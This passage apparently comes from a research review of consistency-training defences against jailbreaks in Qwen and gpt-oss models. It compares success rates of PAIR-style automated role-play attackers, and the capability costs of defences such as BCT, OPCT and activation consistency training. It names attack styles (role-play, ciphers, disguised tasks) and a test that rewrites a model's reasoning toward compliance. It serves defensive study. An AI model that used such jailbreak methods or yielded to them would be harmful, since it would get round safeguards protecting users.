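The second test is much closer to running PAIR itself against the trained model, because its attacker is essentially PAIR with eight streams of five rounds, plus example prompts and special training. This test is needed because BCT stopped nearly all the stored prompts on the two Qwen models but still failed on 12% to 17% of requests against this attacker.

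OPCT's near-zero rates may overstate its protection. The attacker started from examples of PAIR's role-play prompts, the same style that the models had trained on, so the test is weak evidence about attacks that use ciphers or programming tasks. The attacker also learns from its successes, and it gets few against a model that refuses almost everything, so it may never become strong.

OPCT also made some models less capable. It reduced Qwen3-8B's score on the science test GPQA from 57.1% to 37.9%, and on the mathematics test MATH-500 from 80.8% to 59.2%. The scores of gpt-oss-20b fell much less, from 62.6% to 57.6% on GPQA and from 90.6% to 88.4% on MATH-500. BCT cut that model's scores to 3.5% and 6.8%, so its perfect defence there is of little use. OPCT also made all three models worse at following precise instructions.

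*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) describes another version, which trains the model's internal activations after a disguised prompt to match those after the plain request. The training compares activations only at the last few tokens, typically about six, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. PAIR-style prompts succeeded on 62.6% of requests against Qwen3-8B before this training and on none afterwards. On gpt-oss-20b, the rate fell from 12.2% to 4.5%. A trained attacker's success rate was close to zero on three of the five models tested.

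With this method, the model's refusals seem to depend less on its written reasoning. When Shah and colleagues replaced that reasoning with text concluding that the model should comply, the model still tended to refuse, while one trained with BCT often complied. General knowledge scores stayed within a few points of the original.

Without a defence, PAIR-style prompts worked on 38% of requests to Qwen3-8B in one paper and 63% in the other. For gpt-oss-20b, the rates were 36% in the first paper and 12% in the second. The papers used different prompts and scoring thresholds, so a larger fall in success rate in one paper doesn't mean that its method is better.

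Not every form of consistency training works. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tested a variant called MLPCT on three sets of jailbreak prompts. On Qwen3-8B, the jailbreak success rate stayed at 36% on one set and rose from 20% to 25% and from 17% to 27% on the other two. On Qwen3-4B, it rose slightly on all three.
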